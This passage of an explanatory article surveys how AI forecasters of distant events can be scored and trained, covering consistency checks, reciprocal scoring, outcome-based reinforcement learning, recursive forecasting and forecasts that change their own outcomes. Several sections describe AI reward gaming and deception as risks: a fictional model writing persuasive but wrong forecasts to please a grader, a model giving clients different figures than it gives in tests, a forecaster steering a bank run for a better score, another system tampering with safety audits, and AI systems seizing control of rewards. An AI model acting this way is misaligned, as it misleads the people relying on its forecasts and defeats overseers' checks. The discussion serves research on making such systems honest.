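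| Correction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without further training | +4.0% |
| Average ten runs on the same question | −6.6% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% |

The second method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The last method did best, but it was trained on the outcomes of resolved questions, which are not yet available for thirty-year forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on outcomes also reduced contradictions, even though the researchers had not targeted them.

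Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks for questions that resolve by 2028. These let researchers compare models immediately, but the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that resolved within months.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Assessors can also score a forecaster on questions that resolve soon and assume that the skill carries over to distant ones. In their work on backtesting, Paleka and colleagues warn that the skill may not carry over. They also point out that tests are becoming shorter, because developers now release models sooner after their training cutoffs and replace them faster.

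Even over short horizons, the best forecaster can change as the outcome approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets at different times before questions resolved. Accuracy generally improved as resolution approached. Some models beat the market earlier on, but the market overtook them near the end because it incorporated breaking news faster.

Comparing scores on different questions at different horizons can be misleading. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website for amateur forecasters. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for horizons under a year and 0.140 for horizons over five years, mostly because forecasters gave more extreme probabilities on the longer-horizon questions. Perfectly calibrated forecasters who used the same probabilities would have scored 0.138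 and 0.118, a gap of 0.020 compared with the actual gap of 0.022.

In the same data, events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap grew with the horizon. A rough correction fitted to the more active forecasters would lower a 50 per cent forecast to about 45 per cent for horizons under a year, but to 32 per cent for horizons over five years. According to the analysis, these figures should be treated with caution. But if the pattern is real, a correction learned from short-range forecasts would leave long-range ones much too high.

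### Twenty-five years of nuclear forecasts

Few old forecasts are usable as direct evidence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that many historical long-range forecasts were too vague to score, and that reliable data for checking others may no longer exist.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) covers usable forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The table shows average Brier scores. The last column shows the score for giving every case the base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

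| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores worsened at longer horizons partly because more events happened, which also worsened the base-rate score. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25. The nuclear specialists did no better than the base rate at five years, but at 25 their penalty was half the base rate's. An early assessment would have had little chance of detecting their skill, because only one declaration, Pakistan's in 1998, fell within a five-year horizon.

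The nuclear specialists also came closest to compounding risk correctly. Most people who gave a probability of 10 per cent or more for five years raised it too little for longer periods. The specialists' result fits the idea that consistency and accuracy go together, but the evidence is thin. Every "yes" in the nuclear results came from India, Pakistan or North Korea, and Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-changing subjects on which long-range forecasters had a reasonable chance. The study shows that some 25-year forecasts were informative, but not that most are.

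### Partial resolution and milestones

An assessor can begin scoring a long-range forecast before its period ends. Suppose one forecaster gives an earthquake a steady 1 per cent chance each year, while another gives it a 60 per cent chance over thirty years, or about 3 per cent a year. If ten years pass without an earthquake, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 90 per cent and the second 74 per cent. The likelihood ratio of 1.2 favours the first forecaster only slightly, but scoring both on the first ten years avoids the bias of counting only forecasts that resolve early.

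Scoring a thirty-year forecast at year ten requires forecasters to say how their probabilities build up over time, because the thirty-year total doesn't specify what they expect by then. Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to assume the event will eventually happen and give the dates by which it is 25, 50 and 75 per cent likely to have happened.

When an event doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lower probability always scores better. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average 5 per cent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts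 for the full century, at 40 and 42 per cent, so the specialists' better early record gives little reason to change the longer forecast.

Intermediate milestones can provide more evidence than years in which nothing happens, but they may test the wrong knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90 per cent chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses the two numbers. Scoring them on the regime's survival would have favoured the second forecaster. But North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, so the first had the better forecast of whether the regime would get the bomb if it survived.

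### Accuracy and views about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes forecasts from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of various disasters by 2100.

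The most accurate participants did not favour any particular view, so giving them more weight would not settle the disagreement. This result does not show that short-range skill is useless over long horizons, because nobody knows which estimates for 2100 are right.

The scores were also a weak guide to skill. *The forecasting proficiency test*, from Telling the Future and written by a participant in an earlier tournament, estimates that distinguishing consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Forecasters can score well on such questions by expecting continuity, so good scores provide little evidence that they can anticipate change.

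### Agreement with other forecasters

When no related outcome is available, an assessor can score forecasters against one another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into separate groups and asking each person to predict the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the other group to try to forecast the outcome accurately, the best strategy is to do the same.

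However, people can also agree without doing any work. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all research the question carefully, but they would also win if they all answered zero. Karger and colleagues show that careful research is the only stable strategy if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, and if everyone expects careful research to lead them all to the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet because experts often study a question carefully and still disagree.

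A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved within four weeks, about subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The 1,284 participants were randomly divided into three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy (direct scoring), another for closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for direct scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group, in units of the control group's standard deviation. A second measure, which used several points of each person's forecast distribution, favoured direct scoring over reciprocal scoring by 0.61 to 0.51.

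The experiment suggests that rewarding agreement can motivate people almost as well as rewarding accuracy. But it used a skilled reference panel and familiar, short-range questions, so it provides little evidence about subjects on which the whole panel may be wrong. AI progress was such a subject in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. A score based on agreement with the superforecasters would have penalised the experts even though their forecast was more accurate.

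Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, in which a forecaster's reward depends on other people's reports. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose another form. Participants forecast one after another, and the market has some chance of closing after each report. The final forecast, r, then replaces the outcome for all but a few participants. Someone who reported p receives a score of:

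r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

This is the expected log score if the event has probability r, so participants do best by reporting the value they expect r to have on average. If the last forecaster knows everything an earlier one knew and uses any further information correctly, that average equals the earlier forecaster's own probability. Someone who believes the risk is 20 per cent may expect new information to change r, but can't predict in which direction. The same principle makes it possible to train a model on its own later forecasts. But if everyone knows that the last forecaster will say 5 per cent regardless of the evidence, the best report is 5 per cent.

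Practical evidence for self-resolving markets is scarce. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled using the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75 per cent of the replication outcomes correctly. But its participants had expected real outcomes to decide their rewards, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how people would behave if they knew that prices alone would decide them.

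Shared errors are a particular danger with language models, because copies of one model can agree perfectly. If ten copies give 5 per cent to an event with a true probability of 20 per cent, each gets a perfect score for agreement. A forecaster that correctly says 20 per cent receives a squared penalty of 0.0225 for differing from them.

Copies of a model also undermine a safeguard that Karger and colleagues recommend. They calculate that if 50 people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. If 50 copies search in exactly the same way, that chance is 90 per cent. An assessor therefore needs forecasters with different information and methods, and should check whether agreement predicts accuracy on questions that do resolve. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock likewise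 propose using these scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores.

### Old ruptures and balanced rocks

Earthquake forecasters can also test models against traces of past large earthquakes, which can last for thousands of years. Geologists dig trenches across faults, look for layers of sediment that past earthquakes broke, and date the layers above and below each break. If a trench reveals ten ruptures in 1,500 years, and earthquakes strike at random, the 95 per cent interval for the average gap between them is about 80 to 310 years. That record would count strongly against a model that expects a rupture every 40 years, but it could not distinguish an average gap of 120 years from one of 200.

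The check assumes that the record is complete and that the fault still behaves as it did. Erosion can remove evidence of an earthquake, and two earthquakes close together in time can look like one. Modellers often use such records to set their rates, which makes the comparison only a retrospective test. For example, the dates of past Nankai earthquakes cannot independently test the Japanese models that the committee fitted to them.

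Geologists can use precariously balanced rocks to test estimates of how often strong shaking occurs. A boulder on a narrow base will topple if the ground shakes hard enough, so if it is still standing, the ground has not shaken that hard since the boulder became unstable. Geologists use the boulder's shape and the way it rests on its base to estimate how much shaking would topple it. They can estimate how long its surface has been exposed by measuring the rare atoms that cosmic rays produce in rock.

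Suppose a hazard model implies that shaking strong enough to topple a particular rock occurs at random, once every 2,000 years on average. If the rock has been precarious for 10,000 years, its chance of surviving under the model was e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. If erosion made it precarious only 2,000 years ago, that chance was 37 per cent, and its survival is unremarkable. The strength of the test therefore depends heavily on how long the rock has been precarious.

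Selection can mislead geologists too, because they study the rocks that are still standing. If a model gives one rock at each of 150 independent sites a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving, about one rock would be expected to survive by luck even if the model were right. A fair test has to account for places where similar rocks once stood and fell. Studying several rocks at one site doesn't solve the problem, because the same earthquakes shook them all.

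A surviving balanced rock can show only that a model overestimates strong shaking, not that it underestimates it. The rock tests the average hazard over thousands of years, so it provides almost no evidence about how soon the next earthquake will follow the last one, which is the main difference between the two Nankai forecasts.

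## How can a model be trained when the outcome comes too late?

An assessor can use consistency checks or agreement between forecasters to judge a finished model. Using them as rewards in training is riskier, because the model may get better at scoring well on these substitutes for the truth without getting better at forecasting.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that nobody can yet score. An AI system took five minutes and $8 to answer a question about 2040, citing 212 sources and giving a probability of 7 per cent. The blogger could only compare this with another AI system's 8.8 per cent and a human superforecaster's 5 to 10 per cent. A developer training a model on the same question today could reward it for agreeing with those other two forecasts or for convincing a grader, but neither reward would depend on what happens in 2040.

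Arun's *Recursive forecasting* illustrates the danger with a fictional model called Requiem. Its developers could reward it with real outcomes only on questions that resolved within about a month. On questions that took longer, another model graded its answers immediately. Requiem's one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters, but its three-month forecasts are impressive essays that turn out to be wrong. It could have made better long-range forecasts, but its training rewarded it for answers that the other model graded highly. Graders may also struggle to notice the problem because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a coherent chain of reasoning does not always support the conclusion that follows it.

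### Training on resolved questions

Developers can train on real outcomes by using questions that resolved after the model's original training ended. They show the model only news from before the forecast date, to prevent temporal leakage. The model answers each question several times, writing out its reasoning and a probability each time. A proper score compares each probability with the outcome. Training then makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring answers more likely, so nobody has to write ideal answers for the model to copy.

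An early example, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), trained a model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated automatically. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repetition taught it the outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model on questions written automatically from news articles. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that searches for its own evidence and forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome is known.

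| Experiment | Training questions | Reward | Brier score before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | about 110,000 | Brier score | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 | log score | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028, on 3,965 question-dates | Brier score | 0.731 → 0.626 | – |

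Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, with forecasts grouped into ten bands. The Brier scores in the last row are higher partly because they add up the squared errors for every possible answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. The answer the agent rated most likely was correct 50.5 per cent of the time after training, up from 41.6 per cent.

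The forecasting company Mantic had similar success training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. On this scale, always predicting 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

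These improvements are real, but some of the models started from a low level. A Brier score of 0.247 is barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 per cent. Part of the gain may come from learning how often such questions resolve "yes". On Mantic's test, a forecaster that gave every question the previous tournament's base rate of 18.8 per cent would have scored 22.3. Ye and colleagues gave their original and trained models identical articles, and the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Without articles, it was still better by 0.035, so a large part of the improvement did not depend on reading the evidence better. In the 2025 experiment, the trained model still did much worse than Polymarket's prices, which had a Brier score of 0.151.

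### How training can spoil a proper score

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same question. The standard version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. This can undo a proper score's guarantee that reporting honest probabilities maximises the expected reward.

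Suppose a model assigns a probability p of about 10 per cent to events that happen 10 per cent of the time. Under the Brier score, each event that happens pushes the forecast up with a strength of 2(1 − p), or 1.8, and each one that doesn't pushes it down with a strength of 2p, or 0.2. One upward push balances nine downward pushes, so the forecast stays at 10 per cent. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all ten pushes about equally strong, so the nine downward pushes outweigh the upward one and the forecast drifts towards zero. In effect, the division replaces the Brier score with the absolute-difference penalty, which is not proper.

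In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 10 or above 90 per cent. It gave a probability of exactly 0 that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, only 7.9 per cent of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched languages or wrote gibberish. The researchers reduced these problems with extra penalties. Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened both the Brier and log scores but hardly changed how often the most likely answer was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the damage.

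Rare events create another conflict, between keeping training stable and learning about small risks. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. But the model also learns much less about rare disasters from the Brier score, because the score's training signal is so weak at small probabilities. *Future-as-Label* used the log score but limited forecasts to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, so its model could not forecast a risk smaller than one in 1,000.

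### Calibration rewards for reasoning models

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead asked the model for an answer and a confidence q, and used the reward

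R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the best confidence to report is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

The first term is needed because a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. The log score can cause the same problem even with the first term included. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, given with 50 per cent confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would get 0. This loophole exists only when the model chooses its own answer, so fixed yes-or-no questions are not affected. *On the effectiveness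 of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also notes that Damani and colleagues did not demonstrate a model exploiting such loopholes on practical data.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, ordinary training gave 63.0 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Training with the calibration reward gave almost the same accuracy, 62.1 per cent, but a calibration error of only 0.03.

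In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied the same reward to forecasting. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The reward gave their model little reason to guess on hard questions, because an answer with a 5 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.0025. About 40 per cent of the time, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. Adding a point for each correct answer raised that expected reward to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent. Accuracy improved, and the Brier score did not worsen. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly.

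Calibration rewards don't necessarily produce finely graded probabilities. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that, even after calibration training, models' stated confidences cluster on a few values shared by correct and incorrect answers. Such a model may be adequate for events with a probability near 50 per cent but of little use for distinguishing a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

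### Does short-range training help with long-range forecasts?

The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or several weeks. None of these experiments scored forecasts over decades, so the evidence about long horizons is indirect.

Calibration carries over to new subjects to some extent. After training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model had an average calibration error of 0.21 on other sets of questions, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 after ordinary training. But the error was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA. If a change of subject can increase the error this much, moving from three-week to thirty-year predictions may do so too.

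Some lessons from short-term questions could even mislead a model on long-term ones. An event with a steady 1 per cent chance each month will probably not happen within a month, but it has a 97 per cent chance of happening within thirty years. A model that has learned to expect most questions to resolve "no" also needs to learn when to stop expecting this, and it cannot learn that from questions about the next month.

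Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event, instead of one, improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of resolution and by 0.072 for those made more than 14 days before. The training included forecasts made that early, with their real outcomes. This suggests that training at longer horizons helps at those horizons, but developers cannot provide such training for thirty-year questions.

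Results for share prices are less encouraging. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports scores (higher is better) for two models trained on the task and for GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model.

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trained model | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Larger trained model | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The larger trained model was the best overall, but GLM-5.3 was better at long horizons. A developer who chose between them on short-range results would therefore pick the worse one for long-range questions. This doesn't prove that training harmed long-range forecasts, because the models differ in other ways too.

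*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason for caution. It proves that, under certain conditions, a model fitted to predict a system many steps ahead will also predict it well a few steps ahead. A model fitted only a few steps ahead may not predict well further out, because small errors that hardly matter at first can grow.

Chandak and colleagues tested their trained model on questions that resolve by 2028, using Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. In the main text of their paper, Chandak and colleagues report that contradictions fell by 44 per cent on one measure and 19 per cent on another, but their detailed results show falls of only 15 and 4 per cent. On questions paired with their negations, contradictions increased by 46 and 37 per cent. Even the larger reductions reported in the main text would be weak evidence of accuracy.

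### Recursive forecasting

Arun's proposal, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. At each step but the last, the model predicts its own next forecast. Only the last forecast is scored against the real outcome. Arun calls this recursive forecasting and illustrates it with a presidential election on 7 November. The probabilities in the table are invented.

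| Date | What the model predicts | Forecast | Later compared with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | its September forecast | 40% | 46% | 0.0036 |
| 7 September | its October forecast | 46% | 55% | 0.0081 |
| 7 October | whether the candidate will win | 55% | 100% (the candidate wins) | 0.2025 |

The developer rewards the August forecast in September, so the wait is never more than a month. The forecasts should still aim at the truth, as working backward from October shows. The real result decides the October forecast's reward, so the model does best by reporting its true probability. In September, it does best by reporting the average it expects for the October forecast. As in a self-resolving prediction market, that average equals the September model's own probability of a win, provided that the October forecast will be honest and well informed. The same reasoning applies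 in August.

The proposal is for a model that could forecast well but cares mainly about rewards it will receive soon. Requiem might be such a model. The model would also have to want the reward itself. Arun accepts that recursive forecasting would not help if Requiem simply liked pleasing its readers.

### Temporal-difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method that Sutton described in 1988. His example is a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional way to learn is to wait for Saturday and compare every forecast with the weather. In TD learning, Monday's forecast can be corrected as soon as Tuesday's is available. The update rule is:

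V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current forecast, V(s′) is the next one, r is any reward received in between, γ discounts later rewards and α controls how far each update moves the forecast. In the election example, r is 0 and γ is 1. If α is 0.1, the August forecast of 40 per cent would move a tenth of the way towards September's 46 per cent, to 40.6 per cent. TD learning is a way to improve a forecaster's skill, while Arun's main aim is to get a model to use the skill it already has.

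TD learning can estimate the probability of a rare event from much less data than direct estimation needs. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance, so its probability is 0.1 per cent. Estimating that probability directly to within about 30 per cent would take roughly 11,000 observed sequences. Estimating each step separately and multiplying the results would take about 300 observations per step, or 900 in all. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. In the systems it studies, the data needed for direct estimation can grow exponentially with the number of possible states, while the data needed for TD learning grow only polynomially.

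Their proof assumes that the system has a limited number of recognisable states, that the same rules always govern how it moves between them, and that the data include observations starting from every state. Medicine can come close to this, because at any given time hospitals are seeing patients at every stage of a disease. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) applies ideas from TD learning to predicting the time until an event such as a patient's death. Earthquake forecasters might do something similar by pooling data from faults at different stages of building up strain. But the last assumption fails for a one-off question about the world in 2056, because nobody has observations that start in 2055.

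### A thirty-year chain

Suppose a model forecasts in 2026 whether a country will have more than 50 million inhabitants in 2056, and updates its forecast every year. The developer compares each of the first 29 forecasts with the next one, and compares only the last forecast, made in 2055, with the real population.

If every forecast is one percentage point higher than the average value of what it predicts, the errors add up and the 2026 forecast is thirty points too high, so a true probability of 20 per cent would be forecast as 50 per cent. The expected Brier penalty for a one-point bias is only 0.0001 per link, or 0.003 for the whole chain. Scoring the 2026 forecast directly against the outcome would give an expected penalty of 0.09 for the same error, but that can't be done until 2056.

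Training can correct this kind of bias if a developer has enough questions. A one-point bias makes forecasts fall by an average of one point a year, whereas unbiased forecasts should not drift predictably in either direction. If new information typically moves forecasts by about five points a year, a developer would need around 200 independent questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drift within one year.

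But a model that answers 5 per cent every year, whatever happens, has no error in the first 29 links, because it predicts its next forecast perfectly. If the true probability is 60 per cent, the training provides no evidence of the mistake until 2056. Arun acknowledges that without the final comparison, the model could make arbitrary forecasts as long as they agreed with later ones. The argument for honesty therefore depends on the model expecting that comparison to matter, even though it is thirty years away and will affect only the last forecaster's reward.

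Arun also distinguishes errors that enter once from those that build up. If the model has too little information about population growth, that gap affects the result once, however long the chain is. The same is true of a bias toward an optimistic final answer. An error builds up if the model distorts every link, for example by predicting that each later forecast will be a little too optimistic and adjusting its own to match.

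How fast the error grows depends on the score. Suppose the model is biased towards high numbers, as if forecasting p earned it an extra reward of bp. If the expected next forecast is r, the best response under the Brier score is r + b/2, so each link adds the same error, which is one percentage point when b = 0.02. Under the log score, the best response satisfies p = r + bp(1 − p), so a small probability grows by a constant percentage at each link. With b = 0.1, each forecast is initially about 11 per cent higher than the next one, and a true probability of 1 per cent becomes about 19 per cent over thirty links. This is a serious drawback for rare disasters, where the log score otherwise has clear advantages.

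Yearly steps may also be too long, because developers often replace a model within a year, before the reward for its forecast can be used to train it. Monthly steps would solve that problem but increase the number of links to 360, so the bias at each link would have to be twelve times smaller to keep the total the same.

### Conditions for using it

Arun says that the final outcome must be trustworthy and that the developers must control the rewards until it arrives. If the model expects other AI systems to seize that control first, it may give the forecasts those systems would reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before such a takeover could happen. A thirty-year chain would require people to keep control of the rewards for all thirty years.

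The measurement must also capture what the developers want to know. In one of Arun's examples, a model forecasts which method of detecting dangerous AI systems will work best, and developers judge the methods on test systems they deliberately made unsafe. Training would reward the model for recommending a method that does well on those test systems, even if that method would miss real dangers.

The model must believe that the promised reward will follow. If it suspects that it is only being tested and nobody will compare its answer with the next forecast, it may go back to writing whatever looks good. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to AI systems. Such a record would be easier to build with three-month chains than with thirty-year ones.

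Developers should also avoid using the forecasts as targets for training other systems. If they rewarded a second AI system whenever the forecaster predicted that this system would pass future safety audits, it could learn to tamper with the audits instead of becoming safer. Finally, the forecast should not substantially affect the outcome, because a self-fulfilling forecast can get a perfect score.

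Recursive forecasting is still a proposal, and no test of it appears to have been published by early December 2026. The most similar work is AlphaBet, whose agent also forecasts the same event on several dates. But AlphaBet scores every forecast against the final outcome, so it cannot train on a question until the question resolves. Researchers could test Arun's idea on similar questions by training one copy of a model on its own next forecasts and another on the final outcomes, then comparing how accurately they forecast several months ahead.

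## Does a good score show that a forecaster is honest?

Comparing the accuracy of models trained by two methods would show which method produces better forecasts, but not whether either model reports what it believes. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30 per cent and a model believes it is 20 per cent. If training has taught the model to raise such answers and it reports 30, it is dishonest but gets a better expected score than it would for reporting 20. The model might also report 20 in scored tests and 5 to a client who hopes for a low number, in which case its test scores would not show how accurate the client's forecasts are.

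A good score is evidence of accuracy, but we need separate evidence that the model believes its forecast and that it would give the same forecast if nobody were scoring it. Developers cannot reward honesty directly because they cannot observe a model's beliefs, so they reward correct answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets out conditions under which true answers are guaranteed to be honest, and conditions under which that guarantee fails.

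A proper score makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecaster cares about its expected score, rather than its rank or what people do with the forecast. The forecaster must also expect someone to calculate that score, and must be unable to influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this last condition explicitly in 1956. Earthquake forecasts meet it because they can't affect whether an earthquake happens, but forecasts of bank runs, epidemics and elections can often influence the outcome.

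### When a forecast changes the event

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast p that a bank will suffer a run, and frightened depositors react by withdrawing money. The chance of a run is then 0.3 + 0.5p. Only one forecast remains correct after publication: p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives 60 per cent. But the expected Brier score is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

Lower scores are better, so the system does best by announcing 100 per cent, even though the chance of a run is then only 80 per cent.

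| Published forecast | Resulting chance | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecaster usually can't change how unpredictable an event is, so it can only reduce the penalty for error. Here it can also make the event more predictable, which improves its score by more than the error lowers it. The log score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Under the log score, the report with the best expected score is about 82 per cent, but making that report gives the event a chance of about 71 per cent.

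*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper score has cases in which the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. If the link between forecast and outcome varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent. The possible error grows with the forecaster's influence. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most half the slope of that link, or 25 points in the bank example. In 948 simulated questions with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

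For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a score that makes this gap arbitrarily small if they know a limit on the forecaster's influence. Such a score must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small.

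An assessor with enough resolved cases could catch the system that announces 100 per cent, because a fifth of its predicted runs would not happen. Some steering is harder to detect. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank run in which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at 10 or 90 per cent and 0.24 at 60. A system could announce 90 per cent and be perfectly calibrated, although 10 per cent would have been just as accurate and would probably have saved the bank.

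Arun imagines AI companies asking a forecaster whether their rivals will keep to cautious release schedules. It predicts that they will not, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a small effect of this kind. Over five rounds of a choice task, 201 participants saw an AI's predictions of what they would choose. Their accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the prediction method never changed. The participants had adapted to the predictions, but an observer who saw only the scores would have thought the AI had learned.

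A model does not necessarily learn to exploit its influence. If developers repeatedly retrain it to match the last round's outcomes, treating those outcomes as fixed, the bank forecast moves from 30 per cent to 45, then 52.5, and eventually approaches 60. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best, including those that score well because of their influence.

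### Hiding forecasts or tying them to actions

One remedy is to score a forecast only when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small, random share of a system's answers and scoring them automatically against the outcomes. The system gets no reward for the answers people see, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer.

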